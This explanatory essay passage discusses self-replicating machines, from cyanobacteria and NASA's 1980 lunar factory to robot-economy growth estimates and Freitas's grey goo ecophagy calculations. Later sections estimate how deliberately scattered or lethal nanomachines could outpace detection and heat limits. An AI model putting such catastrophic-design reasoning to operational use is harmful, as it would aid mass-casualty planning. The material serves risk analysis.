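Anaerobes survived in places that oxygen did not reach, and they are still common in mud and in the guts of animals. Some can also survive exposure to oxygen. *Widespread deep-sea microorganisms in subseafloor geochemical cycling* (2026) reports strict anaerobes that became relatively more common in a sediment core where the oxygen had run out, about 35,000 years after burial. They had apparently lived through thousands of years in mud containing oxygen, assuming they could not have moved in later.

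Other organisms evolved to use the new gas. Respiration with oxygen yields about fifteen times as much usable energy from sugar as the alternatives, and all animals depend on it. The cyanobacteria killed anaerobes and displaced some life, probably a great deal of it, but they also produced the oxygen that later life needed.

### Whether life has already tried grey goo

Bacteria are also the basis of a common objection to the grey goo scenario. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* describes them as tiny machines that take apart the material around them and build copies of themselves, yet have not consumed everything in billions of years. It argues that artificial replicators, like bacteria, could not travel far without being carried and would run out of raw material.

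Wind, water and animals have carried bacteria to almost every part of the planet and could carry machines of the same size, so the point about travel is weak. The shortage of materials is a better argument, and the history of oxygen illustrates it. Cyanobacteria had sunlight, water and carbon dioxide almost everywhere, but the supply of nitrogen and phosphorus limited their growth. Bacteria that eat organic matter have to compete for food, and viruses and larger microbes prey on them.

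Bacteria, fungi and animals consume nearly everything that photosynthesis produces, most of it within decades. Life persists because plants and algae grow back as fast as they are eaten. A replicator that ate them faster than they could regrow would upset this balance, and so would one that locked up nutrients without releasing them.

Defenders of the grey goo scenario reply that evolution cannot reach every workable design, because it proceeds by changes to existing organisms and every intermediate form has to survive and reproduce. Small mutations are unlikely, for example, ever to produce a mirror bacterium, a hypothetical bacterium whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life. Von Neumann observed that random changes to a machine's copying parts leave its offspring sterile, which suggests why those parts are especially hard for evolution to redesign. An engineer can change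 a hundred parts at once and throw away the versions that fail. A machine built mainly of carbon might need little or no phosphorus, and if so, the phosphorus shortage that held back cyanobacteria would not stop it.

Cyanobacteria provide some support for this reply. Microbes had existed for perhaps more than a billion years before any of them changed the air. Someone who had watched them all that time could have concluded that life had tried everything and that the atmosphere was safe. Photosynthesis may also have been hard to evolve. *Photosynthesis Has Been Established Only Once* (2026) argues for a single origin. But a single origin does not prove that photosynthesis was hard to evolve, because the first photosynthetic microbes may have occupied the best habitats and left no room for later ones to develop.

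Our survival is also poor evidence that bacteria are unlikely to consume all other life. If they had done so, nobody would be here, so people would find themselves on a planet where this had not happened whether such disasters are rare or common.

The reply shows only that untried designs may exist, not that any of them would work as a replicator outdoors. The objection therefore remains good evidence against replicators that resemble bacteria in their materials, energy and enemies. It is much weaker evidence against machines that differ from bacteria in all three, if anyone can build them.

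The Great Oxidation Event shows that a replicator need not be intelligent to damage life across a planet. Nothing designed cyanobacteria, and they had no plan and no use for the oxygen in the air. But the event gives little reason to fear a sudden catastrophe. Even if respiration and reductants consumed none of the oxygen, photosynthesis at today's rate would take thousands of years to produce the amount now in the atmosphere, and the real process took far longer. To remove all of that oxygen in one year, machines would have to consume it about 3,700 times as fast as photosynthesis now releases it.

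The levels of scarcer gases, such as carbon dioxide, could change faster. The air contains a little under 10^15 kg of carbon as carbon dioxide, about seven years' supply for photosynthesis at the rate used above. Respiration and decay normally return the carbon that photosynthesis removes. A replicator that took in carbon dioxide as fast as photosynthesis does, but kept the carbon, could starve plants within years.

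## Factories and robots that build copies of themselves

Cyanobacteria build every part of themselves from sunlight, air and seawater. Nobody has made a machine that can do the same, although engineers have worked out in some detail what it would need.

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proposed "artificial living plants", machines that would extract minerals from seawater, refine them using sunlight and assemble copies of themselves. People would harvest the machines for materials such as magnesium. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) lists these plants among the possible uses of self-replicating machines, and says they would require international controls, agreed growing areas and attention to nature conservation. Although their purpose is benign, the machines would still compete with living things for space.

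### A factory on the Moon

The NASA volume also contains a design for a self-replicating factory, which a team of engineers drew up at a summer study in 1980. The factory would reach the Moon as a 100-tonne "seed", spread out into a disc 120 metres across, and then build more factory machinery from lunar soil. It would have to make its own parts, unlike von Neumann's constructor, which had a stock of ready-made ones.

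| Part of the seed | Estimated mass (tonnes) | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | 1 | Guide the mobile robots |
| Paving robots | 12 | Melt soil into a floor of basalt slabs |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | Dig and haul soil |
| Chemical plant | 15.3–76.4 | Extract elements from the soil |
| Fabrication plant | 0.1–20.4 | Cast and cut parts |
| Assembly, storage and repair | 6.1–7.2 | Put the parts together |
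| Central computer | 2.2 | Control everything else |
| Solar canopy | 22 | Supply electricity |

The mining robots would dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and later fill its inner edge with waste so the floor could expand outwards. The chemical plant would dissolve minerals in hydrofluoric acid to recover metals and other elements. A roof of solar cells, three or four metres up, would grow with the floor.

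The team assumed that a 100-tonne seed would copy itself in one year, partly because earlier studies had used similar figures. A hundred tonnes was also about what four Apollo missions could have landed, and much of the equipment would have been hard to shrink further. The team then estimated that the seed's parts would total between 63 and 146 tonnes and need between 0.5 and 11.5 megawatts, with 1.7 megawatts as the nominal figure. The one-year copying time is therefore a target that these rough estimates do not rule out, rather than a prediction.

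The study's growth table counts in working years, each of which takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory on the Moon spends half its time in the dark. If each factory builds its own copy, there are 512 factories after ten working years. If all the existing factories cooperate on each new one, there are 12,367, because every new factory starts helping sooner. The study's best-known claim, that output could reach about a million tonnes a year within ten years, depends on this faster growth. At the slower rate, one seed factory would take about 65 calendar years to produce the roughly three billion factories that would cover the Moon.

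The team did not intend growth to go that far. In another layout, each factory builds three copies and then switches to making useful goods, so there are 40 factories after three generations.

The team estimated that describing the factory would take about 272 billion bits of memory (34 gigabytes), more than 200,000 times the million bits that Freitas and Merkle thought enough for many replicators. The computers would also need a wide range of skills to schedule production, diagnose faults and respond to emergencies. The team allowed for people on Earth to do some of this work by remote control.

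### How much of itself the factory could make

The team aimed for complete closure in materials, parts and energy, though not necessarily in information, as Freitas and Merkle point out. To test materials closure, it calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process to obtain enough of each element n:

R_n = O_n / (E_n × I_n)

where O_n is the element's share of the finished factory, I_n is its share of the soil, and E_n is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team took to be 93 per cent. For example, aluminium makes up 6.8 per cent of the soil in the Moon's dark plains. If half the factory were aluminium, each kilogram of factory would need about 8 kilograms of soil. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million, so if the factory were just 1 per cent copper, each kilogram would need about 750 kilograms of soil.

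The chemical plant can extract several elements from the same soil, so complete closure requires only as much soil as the most demanding element. If the factory processes a smaller amount, R, for each kilogram of its own mass, it runs short of some elements. Its closure is then

C = the sum, over all elements, of O_n × min(1, R/R_n).

The last factor is 1 for an element in sufficient supply and less than 1 for one that falls short.

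A factory with the mix of 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. A design that avoids rare elements would need only 18 elements and 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram, so a 100-tonne copy would take 4,500 tonnes of soil instead of about 300,000. With either mix, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory would supply 90 per cent of the material (90 per cent closure), so most of the digging would be for the last 10 per cent.

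The evidence for parts closure was weaker. To prove it, the team would have had to list every screw, spring and wire, and show that the factory could make enough of each within a year. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, estimates that compiling the list alone would take tens of thousands of hours. It assumes instead that the factory has about a million parts of a thousand kinds, and argues that four processes could make most of them: casting in plaster moulds, cutting with lasers, depositing metal vapour in thin sheets, and spinning molten rock into thread. The casting robot would have to shape a mould every 30 seconds, all year. The argument makes it plausible that the factory could make its own brackets and shafts, but is weaker evidence that it could make its most precise parts.

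Earlier studies of space factories that did not have to copy themselves had reached 90 to 96 per cent closure. The remaining parts, called "vitamins", would come from Earth and included microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. NASA's team wanted its factory to make even its own chips, but conceded that importing 5 to 10 per cent might be cheaper.

### Why the last few per cent is the hardest

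Some of the missing parts are very light but need heavy equipment to make. A chip weighs a few grams, but the appendix allows 7 tonnes for a plant to make the factory's chips. The lower estimate for the whole fabrication plant is 137 kilograms, so it cannot include the chip plant. Even 7 tonnes looks small now, because the machines that print today's finest circuits weigh more than 150 tonnes each, which is more than the entire seed. A lunar factory could use older and simpler chips, but then it would have less computing power to control everything else.

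Bearings are difficult to make because they have to be precise. The balls in a good bearing are round to within a thousandth of a millimetre, while plaster casting is accurate to about a tenth of a millimetre. To make its own bearings, the factory would need hard steel, grinding machines and accurate gauges. Those machines contain bearings too, along with other parts that the factory may not be able to make.

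Filling one gap can therefore open others. Suppose that each missing part calls for new equipment, which on average contains k further parts that the factory cannot make. The total number of parts to add is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

as long as k is less than 1. If k is 0.5, each gap adds two parts to the list, and if k is 0.9 it adds ten. If k is 1 or more, the list never ends. NASA's team argued that k must eventually fall below 1, because the world's machines, taken together, already make all the world's machines. But people operate those machines, and there are a great many of them. The team did not know how small a self-sufficient collection could be.

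*Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes to avoid this problem by starting without closure. People would land 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years and operate it remotely. At first the equipment could make only some of its own parts, but it would gradually make more until it needed nothing from Earth. By then it would have grown to at least 156 tonnes.

A factory that is slightly short of closure still depends heavily on its supplier. If 4 per cent of a 100-tonne factory has to come from Earth, each copy needs a 4-tonne delivery. Starting from one factory, ten doublings would need a total of about 4,100 tonnes, and the deliveries would have to double as fast as the number of factories.

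### What laboratories have built

The NASA team suggested developing the technology in four steps. First, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy would have to do the same. Second, the robot would also make other products. Third, it would make its own parts from metal bars and sheets. Fourth, it would start from ores and soil. The self-replicating devices that laboratories have built are still at the first step, or only part of the way through it.

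The geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger described one of the simplest self-replicating machines in *Nature* in 1957. They made wooden blocks of two shapes and placed them in a row in a tray. When the tray was shaken from side to side, loose blocks bumped into one another without joining. But if the tray also held a pair that was already hooked together, the pair's tilt made neighbouring blocks tilt and hook together in the same way. A pair with the shapes in the opposite order produced pairs in that order, so the blocks had a simple form of inheritance. The Penroses had to supply finished blocks, and the energy came from the shaking.

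In 2005 Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University built a robot from four cubes, each 10 centimetres wide. Each cube contained a motor, electromagnets and a small computer, and its two halves could swivel against each other. The tower of cubes bent over, picked up new cubes from fixed points and stacked them into a second tower, which helped by bending as it grew. The copy was complete in about two and a half minutes. A bacterium that doubles in twenty minutes takes eight times as long, but it also makes its own proteins, whereas the researchers supplied the robot with finished cubes and electricity.

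In 2021, Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston and colleagues reported a self-replicating device made of living cells. They let cells from frog embryos form clumps, often called xenobots, which swam by beating tiny hairs. In a dish of loose frog cells, the clumps pushed some of the cells into piles. Over about five days, the larger piles developed into new swimming clumps, which could sometimes make piles of their own. With round clumps, this usually ended after one generation because the offspring were too small to gather enough cells. A computer search found that C-shaped clumps worked better, continuing the process for up to four generations. The xenobots only collected the loose cells, which came from embryos and already contained their own machinery and food.

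In 2025 Philippe Wyder, Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University described "robot metabolism", in which robots grow by taking in parts from their surroundings or from other robots. The parts were motorised bars that could lengthen and shorten, with magnets at each end. Bars crawled together into flat shapes and then folded into a three-dimensional robot. One pyramid-shaped robot picked up an extra bar and used it as a walking stick to move downhill about two-thirds faster. The robots grew but did not replicate, and every bar was supplied with its motor, battery and electronics already built in. But the work shows how machines could reuse one another's parts instead of making new ones.

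None of these devices could displace life outside the laboratory, because none can obtain more parts there. They do show that assembling a copy from ready-made parts can require very little intelligence, since Penrose's blocks did it without a computer.

### Solar panels and duckweed

Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's 1986 warning that artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time could out-compete real plants. Today's solar panels are more efficient still, and a typical one turns about 20 per cent of the sunlight that reaches it into electricity. Duckweed, a small plant that floats on ponds, stores perhaps 2 per cent as plant matter, but in good conditions it can double in two or three days.

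The comparison depends on what it costs to build the collector. The energy payback time is how long a collector takes to gather as much energy as its manufacture used:

payback time = energy needed to make it / energy it collects per day.

A modern solar panel takes roughly a year to collect as much energy as was used to make it. If sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night, a square metre of panel collects 40 watts, or about 3.5 million joules a day, so making it took about 1,260 million joules. A square metre of duckweed collects only 4 watts, or 0.35 million joules a day. But a dense mat contains only about 60 grams of dry matter per square metre, which holds about a million joules.

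| | Solar panel, 1 m² | Duckweed, 1 m² |
|---|---|---|
| Energy collected per day | 3.5 million joules | 0.35 million joules |
| Energy needed to make it | 1,260 million joules | 1 million joules |
| Payback time | about 365 days | about 3 days |

The panel collects ten times as much energy as the duckweed, but takes more than a thousand times as much energy to make. Improving its efficiency would help only a little. Even if it turned all the sunlight into electricity, the panel would need 73 days to generate the energy used to make it.

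The comparison also favors the panel, because it leaves out the mines, furnaces and glassworks that a self-copying panel would have to build. Duckweed takes three days to collect the energy needed to build its own body, which is close to its real doubling time because almost all of that body either collects energy or helps build more duckweed.

Duckweed needs still, nutrient-rich water, whereas panels can stand in a desert. A tall structure can also shade a faster-growing plant. Drexler's artificial leaves might be far thinner than panels. If making a square metre of leaf took a thousandth of the energy needed for a square metre of panel, the leaf could recover that energy in about nine hours. His warning is therefore plausible only if the leaves take very little energy to build, however efficient their solar cells are.

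### How fast a robot economy could double

Factories have used robots to make robots for decades. The NASA appendix describes a Japanese plant, due to open in late 1980, where FANUC planned to have robots build industrial robots with only 100 people supervising. People still supplied the materials and many of the components, and made the decisions.

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They warn against reading much into this rate, because production started from a very small number and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Annual output of robotic arms, which factories have used for much longer, was about 570,000 and doubling every eight years. Both rates describe output from factories that people run, so they do not measure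 how fast robots could copy themselves. Denain and Rivière mostly set that question aside, since it would matter only after many capable robots were in use.

They also find that the obstacles to closure are different at the scale of the world economy. Ball bearings, one of NASA's vitamins, are no obstacle, since the world makes tens of billions a year. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Existing factories make enough of these for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Producers could expand output, but a new robot factory takes at least six months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West.

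Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, consider what would happen if robots and AI could do all the work. They write for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. In their account, many kinds of machine in many factories together build copies of themselves, much as Butler's treatise imagined, though no single robot copies itself. They estimate that with current physical technology the number of robots could at first double in about a year, though they also mention a few years in an appendix.

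Davidson and Hadshar reached the figure in two ways. First, they looked at American manufacturing, which had about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment in 2022 and added about $2.6 trillion of value that year. At that rate, it would take about two years to produce as much value as its buildings and equipment hold. They shortened this to a year or less, mainly because they expect AI to run factories far better than people do. Second, they imagined a humanoid robot that costs $100,000, works day and night, and is twice as productive as an average worker. It would do $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Building new factories at that speed would be very expensive, so they raised the estimate to between one and two years, then reduced it to about one because AI would replace much of the paid labour.

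A factory may produce goods worth as much as itself without making the things needed to build another factory, so prices are a poor guide to closure. To address this, Damon Binder uses government tables of what each industry buys from the others in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He calculates how fast the economy's equipment could reproduce itself if it no longer needed human labour. His main result, as given in Forethought's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is again a doubling roughly every year.

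All of these estimates assume very capable AI. Davidson and Hadshar suppose it is cheap and abundant, and they expect rapid industrial growth to begin only after rapid growth in AI's abilities. Binder assumes artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He wrote in 2026, in AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, that current systems were not close to it. Such a robot economy would therefore not be an example of simple machines displacing life.

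Chip production may slow the growth. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that doubling the production of advanced chips every year could be the hardest part, but doubted that this would prevent fast growth overall. Energy also limits growth. If an economy runs on solar panels that take a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, it cannot double every few weeks, however quickly its robots can build robots. It would first need panels that take much less energy to make, or another source of power. A person who shared Moorhouse (2026), the interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder had shown that such growth is possible but had said very little about how likely it is.

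Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double faster as robots become cheaper to make. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled one to five times, and Davidson and Hadshar apply this range to robots. They use animals with brains as a rough limit. Fruit flies can double their numbers in about a day in ideal conditions, and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest that robot doubling times might eventually fall to days or weeks. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that this should not count as a limit, because engineers might improve on evolution. But fruit flies eat food that other organisms have made, so their doubling time leaves out much of the work that a robot economy would have to do.

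Growth would stop when the robots ran out of energy. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run about 10^14 humanoid robots, if each used as much power as a human body. That is more than ten thousand robots for every person alive. To supply them, solar panels that convert 20 per cent of sunlight into electricity would have to cover about a quarter of the Earth's surface, nearly the area of all the land. Few plants could grow under the panels, so the robots could destroy most life on land without eating anything or using up the oxygen in the air.

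## Nanomachines that eat living matter

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned first about artificial plants with inedible leaves, then about artificial "bacteria" that would use living things as food. They could digest almost anything, drift on the wind like pollen, and copy themselves fast enough to turn the living world to dust within days. Drexler thought they might be too tough, small and quick to stop unless people had prepared, and noted that people already had trouble controlling viruses and fruit flies.

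This is the grey goo scenario, although the machines need not be grey or gooey. Drexler used the name and compared the machines with crabgrass, a common lawn weed, to warn against the idea that whatever wins an evolutionary contest must be valuable.

The scenario reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when Wired magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology share a danger that earlier weapons lacked, because their products can copy themselves. He also feared that knowledge alone might let a small group build a replicator, whereas nuclear weapons require rare materials and closely guarded information.

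Joy quoted Drexler's passage at length and added that grey goo could come from "a simple laboratory accident". He wanted people to give up research into the most dangerous technologies, partly because he thought any defence would be just as dangerous. He also thought machines that could build things molecule by molecule were quite likely within twenty years, a forecast that has not come true.

Writing in *Manifest Technology* that October, Dixon (2000) called the essay a controversial cover story. According to University of Toronto Magazine, Michael Crichton used grey goo in his novel *Prey* (2002), in which swarms of tiny flying robots evolve and infect people.

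Within weeks of Joy's essay, Freitas, then a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to calculate how fast the machines could consume the living world, which neither Joy's essay nor Drexler's passage had done. He called the process ecophagy, meaning the eating of an ecosystem. His paper, a preprint about machines that do not exist, combines well-established physics, such as the rate at which a warm planet loses heat, with guesses about future engineering, such as the energy needed to build a nanomachine.

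### Why the machines would eat living things

Freitas assumed the machines would be made mostly of diamondoid, so they would need a lot of carbon. Living matter is about 23 per cent carbon by weight, if the human body is typical, while the Earth's crust is only about 0.03 per cent. Coal deposits hold at least ten times as much carbon as all living things, but they lie underground, away from the oxygen needed to burn them.

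Living matter also supplies energy. By Freitas's figures, an average square metre of land carries about 10 kg of living matter, which could yield about 100 million joules if the machines ate it. Bright sunshine would take at least ten eight-hour days to deliver that much energy to the same area. Rock supplies little energy by comparison, because its radioactivity is far too weak and most of it has already reacted with oxygen.

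Freitas also considered machines that would consume rock. These "grey lichens" would be made of silicon, aluminium and other elements common in rock, and would get their energy from sunlight. If they covered all the land and used 30 per cent of the visible light, they would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of all living things. By then, they would have converted the top centimetre of the continents. They would take the ground and light that plants need, without eating the plants themselves.

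Living matter is hard to digest because it is so varied. Wood, bone, leaf wax and muscle need different chemical treatment, and even the fastest-growing bacteria can digest only some kinds of food. Freitas and Merkle quote a list from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology of five capabilities that grey goo would have to combine in one small package: moving around, protecting itself with a shell, carrying its own instructions and computer, breaking down its food, and building new parts.

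A replicator that ate only one material would be much simpler. Freitas thought that the greatest near-term risk might come from such machines, which could eat the rubber in tyres or the tar in asphalt, for example. Vehicles would carry them from road to road. Replicators that ate asphalt could do enormous damage even if they could not digest living matter. Freitas estimated that the world's road asphalt weighed about 3 × 10^13 kg, or 0.6 per cent as much as all living matter.

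### How fast they could copy and spread

Freitas based his smallest replicator on a robot arm that Drexler had designed on paper. The arm would contain four million atoms and place a million molecules per second. Freitas estimated that a machine with two such arms and a simple computer would need at least 70 million atoms. If each movement added one atom, the two arms could place them all in 35 seconds. He took 100 seconds as a reasonable minimum for the machine to copy itself.

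Faster arms might cut this to one second, but they would give off much more heat, and heat causes mistakes. In one example, a tiny force sensor gives a wrong reading 0.2 per cent of the time at room temperature and 16 per cent at about 700 °C. Freitas therefore thought one second was probably out of reach.

His estimate that an unhindered conversion would take 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours, assumes that each machine copies itself in 100 seconds. But the 70 million atoms are a minimum, and a machine that could also digest wood and protect itself would probably be bigger. A machine with ten times as many atoms and the same two arms would take about 1,000 seconds to copy itself, and the conversion would take about 20 hours.

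These times also assume that every machine has food within reach. Machines that started in one place would first have to spread around the world. If there are N starting points, evenly spaced, and the machines travel at a speed v, the time needed is roughly

t = √(4πR² / N) / v

where R is the radius of the Earth. At a wind speed of 10 metres a second, the 30 days or so needed from one starting point fall to about three days with 100 starting points and six hours with 10,000. To spread within 7,600 seconds, the machines would need about 90,000 starting points.

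Machines released by accident from a single laboratory therefore could not consume all living matter in an afternoon, however fast they copied themselves. Only machines that someone had deliberately scattered could come close to that speed. An accidental release would probably take more than a month, because winds do not blow steadily outwards from one place, and air takes about a year to mix between the northern and southern hemispheres.

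Scarce elements could slow the copying as well. For each element, Freitas divided the share that a machine would need by the share available in living matter or in the Earth's crust, whichever was richer. Sulphur was the scarcest. It made up between 3.65 and 7.98 per cent of the nanomachine parts that he looked at, but only 0.197 per cent of living matter:

7.98 / 0.197 ≈ 41.

A machine that needed this much sulphur would take up to 41 times as long to copy itself. By the same method, a shortage of nitrogen could slow copying 19-fold and a shortage of phosphorus 13-fold. These ratios are only a rough guide, because they come from designs for a pump, a gear and a positioning device, none of which copies itself. Freitas thought that careful design could largely avoid shortages of nitrogen, phosphorus and fluorine.

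Even a 41-fold delay would extend 7,600 seconds to only about three and a half days. If the machines took all their sulphur from living matter, their total mass would reach only about a tenth of what Freitas supposed, but they would still have eaten every living thing.

### The heat limit

To work out how tightly waste heat would limit the machines, Freitas began with the Stefan–Boltzmann law, which gives the heat that a warm surface radiates. Once the temperature is steady, the Earth radiates as much heat as it receives:

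P_nano + P_solar = 4πR² × e × σ × T⁴

Here P_nano is the heat from the machines, and P_solar is the heat from sunlight, which he took as 1.75 × 10^17 watts. T is the surface temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). The Earth's surface area is 4πR², e describes how readily the surface radiates (he used 0.97), and σ is a physical constant. With the numbers filled in, the right-hand side is about 2.8 × 10^7 × T⁴.

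Without any machines, the equation gives a temperature of 281 kelvins, or 8 °C. This is a little colder than the real average, because the calculation leaves out greenhouse gases, although it also ignores the sunlight that clouds and ice reflect. If the machines warm the Earth by 4 °C, to 285 kelvins, the surface radiates about 1.85 × 10^17 watts. Subtracting the heat from sunlight leaves

P_nano ≈ 1.0 × 10^16 watts.

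This is about 500 times the rate at which people now use energy. It is also the most heat the machines can release without warming the Earth further.

The next step was to find how long the last doubling would take, since that is when half of the machines appear. If the last doubling releases an amount of heat E, it must last at least

t_last = E / (4πR² × e × σ × T⁴ − P_solar).

Freitas put the total mass of living things at 5 × 10^15 kg and used Drexler's estimate that building with carbon-rich materials would release about 100 million joules per kilogram. Multiplying these gives 5 × 10^23 joules. The Earth would need 5 × 10^7 seconds to lose that heat at a rate of 1.0 × 10^16 watts, or about 19 months, which Freitas rounded to 20.

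A hotter Earth loses heat faster because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the machines could finish sooner if they warmed the planet by more than 4 °C. Wasting less energy on each copy could also speed them up. The table shows how long the last doubling would take in different cases. The 38 MJ row uses Freitas's figure for the energy that living things use to fix a kilogram of carbon.

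| Energy released per kg | Earth warms by 4 °C | Earth warms by 19 °C | Earth reaches 100 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 MJ | 14 hours | 3 hours | 23 minutes |
| 1 MJ | 6 days | 27 hours | 4 hours |
| 10 MJ | 2 months | 11 days | 38 hours |
| 38 MJ | 7 months | 6 weeks | 6 days |
| 100 MJ | 19 months | 4 months | 16 days |

Freitas treated the boiling point of water as a practical upper limit on temperature, because above it the machines could no longer use chemistry that depends on liquid water. At around 230 °C, wood can catch fire, which would destroy the machines' food. Neither limit would protect living things, most of which would die long before the Earth reached 100 °C.

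The machines would reach the heat limit early. If they copied themselves every 100 seconds, released 100 MJ per kilogram, and warmed the Earth by no more than 19 °C, they would reach it at a mass of about 5 × 10^10 kg, only 0.001 per cent of the mass of all living things. A single machine's descendants could grow to that mass in about two hours if they had food within reach. Freitas calculated that the rest of the conversion would then take about seven months.

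Freitas calculated that burning all living matter would release about 10^23 joules, which would warm the oceans by only about a hundredth of a degree if it spread through them evenly. But the machines would be on leaves and wood, and still air conducts heat poorly. If the heat stayed where they released it, it would raise the temperature of the machines and their food by thousands of degrees.

### Problems with the 20-month figure

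Freitas's figure of 20 months covers only the last doubling. The earlier doublings under the heat limit would take about another 20 months, so by his method the whole conversion would take more than three years. His figure of seven months for 19 °C of warming includes the earlier doublings, so the two figures are hard to compare.

Freitas probably overestimated the time by a wide margin, mainly because he applied Drexler's estimate of 100 MJ per kilogram of finished product to each kilogram of living matter. By his own account, only about 23 per cent of that matter would end up in the machines.

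Freitas's last doubling releases 5 × 10^23 joules, more heat than the food could supply. He calculated that burning the entire living world would release a fifth of that. The machines could also run on sunlight, but the equation already counts all the sunlight as heat, so this would not warm the Earth any further. The extra heat should therefore be at most about 10^23 joules, which the Earth could lose in about four months at 4 °C of warming.

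Freitas's estimate of living matter also looks too high. He put its carbon at 1.1 × 10^15 kg, or 1,100 billion tonnes, while a widely used modern estimate is about 550 billion tonnes. Halving the carbon removes only one doubling of the nanobot population, but it also halves the heat and so the time needed to lose it. His estimate of 20 months falls to ten, and the corrected estimate of four months falls to two. Even these times may be too long, because his figure of 10^23 joules treats living matter as dry wood, when much of it is water.

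Machines that really needed 100 MJ for every kilogram of product might not get enough chemical energy from living matter to turn all of it into machines. They would have to wait for sunlight or leave some of the carbon unused. Freitas recognised this possibility, but added that the unused carbon might escape into the air as carbon dioxide, so the living things it came from would be lost anyway.

### The dispute over energy

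The computer scientist Hal Finney challenged the energy estimate within weeks. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, welcomed the paper's hard numbers but objected that they made the replicators less energy-efficient than green plants. Freitas put natural carbon fixation at 38 MJ per kilogram and the machines at 100 MJ. Advocates of nanotechnology usually expect it to outperform biology, and both Drexler and Ralph Merkle, another nanotechnology researcher, thought copying could in principle produce very little waste heat. Drexler put the theoretical minimum at about 0.1 MJ per kilogram.

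Finney calculated that at 10 MJ per kilogram, Freitas's seven months would shrink to about three weeks. He added that Drexler's figure of 100 MJ was for systems whose designers had not tried to save energy, whereas anyone designing machines to avoid detection would try very hard to save it.

The 38 MJ figure for plants is per kilogram of carbon, while the 100 MJ figure for the machines is per kilogram of finished machine, and the designs Freitas examined were only 20 to 58 per cent carbon. Per kilogram of carbon, the machines would release about 170 to 500 MJ, which strengthens Finney's objection.

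But the 38 MJ may be the energy that plants store in each kilogram of carbon they fix. Freitas obtained it by dividing the power that goes into photosynthesis, 1.4 × 10^14 watts, by the rate at which plants fix carbon. The result is close to the energy stored in glucose. Glucose holds 16 MJ per kilogram and is 40 per cent carbon, so it stores 40 MJ per kilogram of carbon. If the 38 MJ is stored energy, it leaves out the sunlight that plants waste, which is most of what reaches them. Freitas's machines might then be no less efficient than plants.

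Freitas chose a high figure because he expected early nanotechnology to be wasteful and thought that a machine able to digest many kinds of living matter would need especially complicated chemistry. Finney replied that the paper should have made clear that it was describing immature technology, although its abstract refers to "current and foreseeable" designs. The paper's reassuring conclusion therefore depends on the first dangerous replicators being crude, which nobody can check because none has been built.

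Finney went too far in the other direction when he wrote that a replicator with Drexler's minimum energy use could finish in minutes, perhaps in as little as 76 seconds. That time comes from a calculation with no heat limit and assumes one-second copying, which Freitas thought probably unachievable. Even at 0.1 MJ per kilogram, Freitas's equation gives 23 minutes for the last doubling if the Earth heats to boiling point, or three hours if it warms by 19 °C, and the machines would first have to spread around the world.

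He had a stronger case for calling the 20-month scenario absurd. Freitas chose 4 °C of warming because he thought climate monitoring would immediately detect about that much. But people would notice forests and cities disappearing without measuring the temperature. The machines would be discovered before they had eaten half of all living things, so their makers would have little reason to slow the conversion to limit warming.

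Yudkowsky (2000) agreed with Finney the next day in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*. He added that nanotechnology would probably produce more ordinary weapons first, such as better fighter jets and huge numbers of nuclear weapons, and that it would not be safe even if Freitas were right about everything.

### Eating slowly and growing elsewhere

The heat limit restricts how fast the machines can eat, but not how much they eat in total. A slow replicator would still have to eat living matter faster than it grows back. Freitas estimated that living things could replace at least 2 × 10^13 kg of lost matter a year and at most about 5 × 10^14 kg, the upper figure being roughly everything that plants produce in a year. The machines would therefore have to eat between 0.4 and 10 per cent of all living matter every year to outpace regrowth.

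At the top of that range, machines that released 100 MJ for each kilogram they ate would warm the Earth by only about 0.6 °C. At the bottom, the warming would be far too small to notice. A slow replicator could therefore destroy most life over decades without producing much heat, but people would have years to study it and look for ways to kill it.

Machines could also multiply on the seabed before attacking life on land, a scenario Freitas called "grey plankton". Deposits of frozen methane there hold roughly ten times as much carbon as living things. The machines would make solid carbon by combining methane with dissolved carbon dioxide, but this reaction releases only about 0.5 MJ per kilogram of carbon. A machine that needed 100 MJ to make a kilogram of product would have to process about 200 kg of carbon. Freitas suggested that the machines might carry oxygen down from the surface in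 tiny tanks to burn the methane, which would give them more energy but require a more complicated machine.

Machines designed to kill would not have to eat their victims. Freitas described an attack in which replicators multiply quietly, then stop copying and start destroying tissue. In his rough calculation, about 40 grams of nanomachines spread through a person's body could destroy a tenth of it in one second, while a milligram would take about 60 years. Forty grams for each of eight billion people comes to about 3 × 10^8 kg. Machines that copy themselves every 100 seconds and release 100 MJ per kilogram would need about 30 times that mass to warm the Earth by 4 °C, so machines designed to kill could kill everyone without reaching the heat limit.

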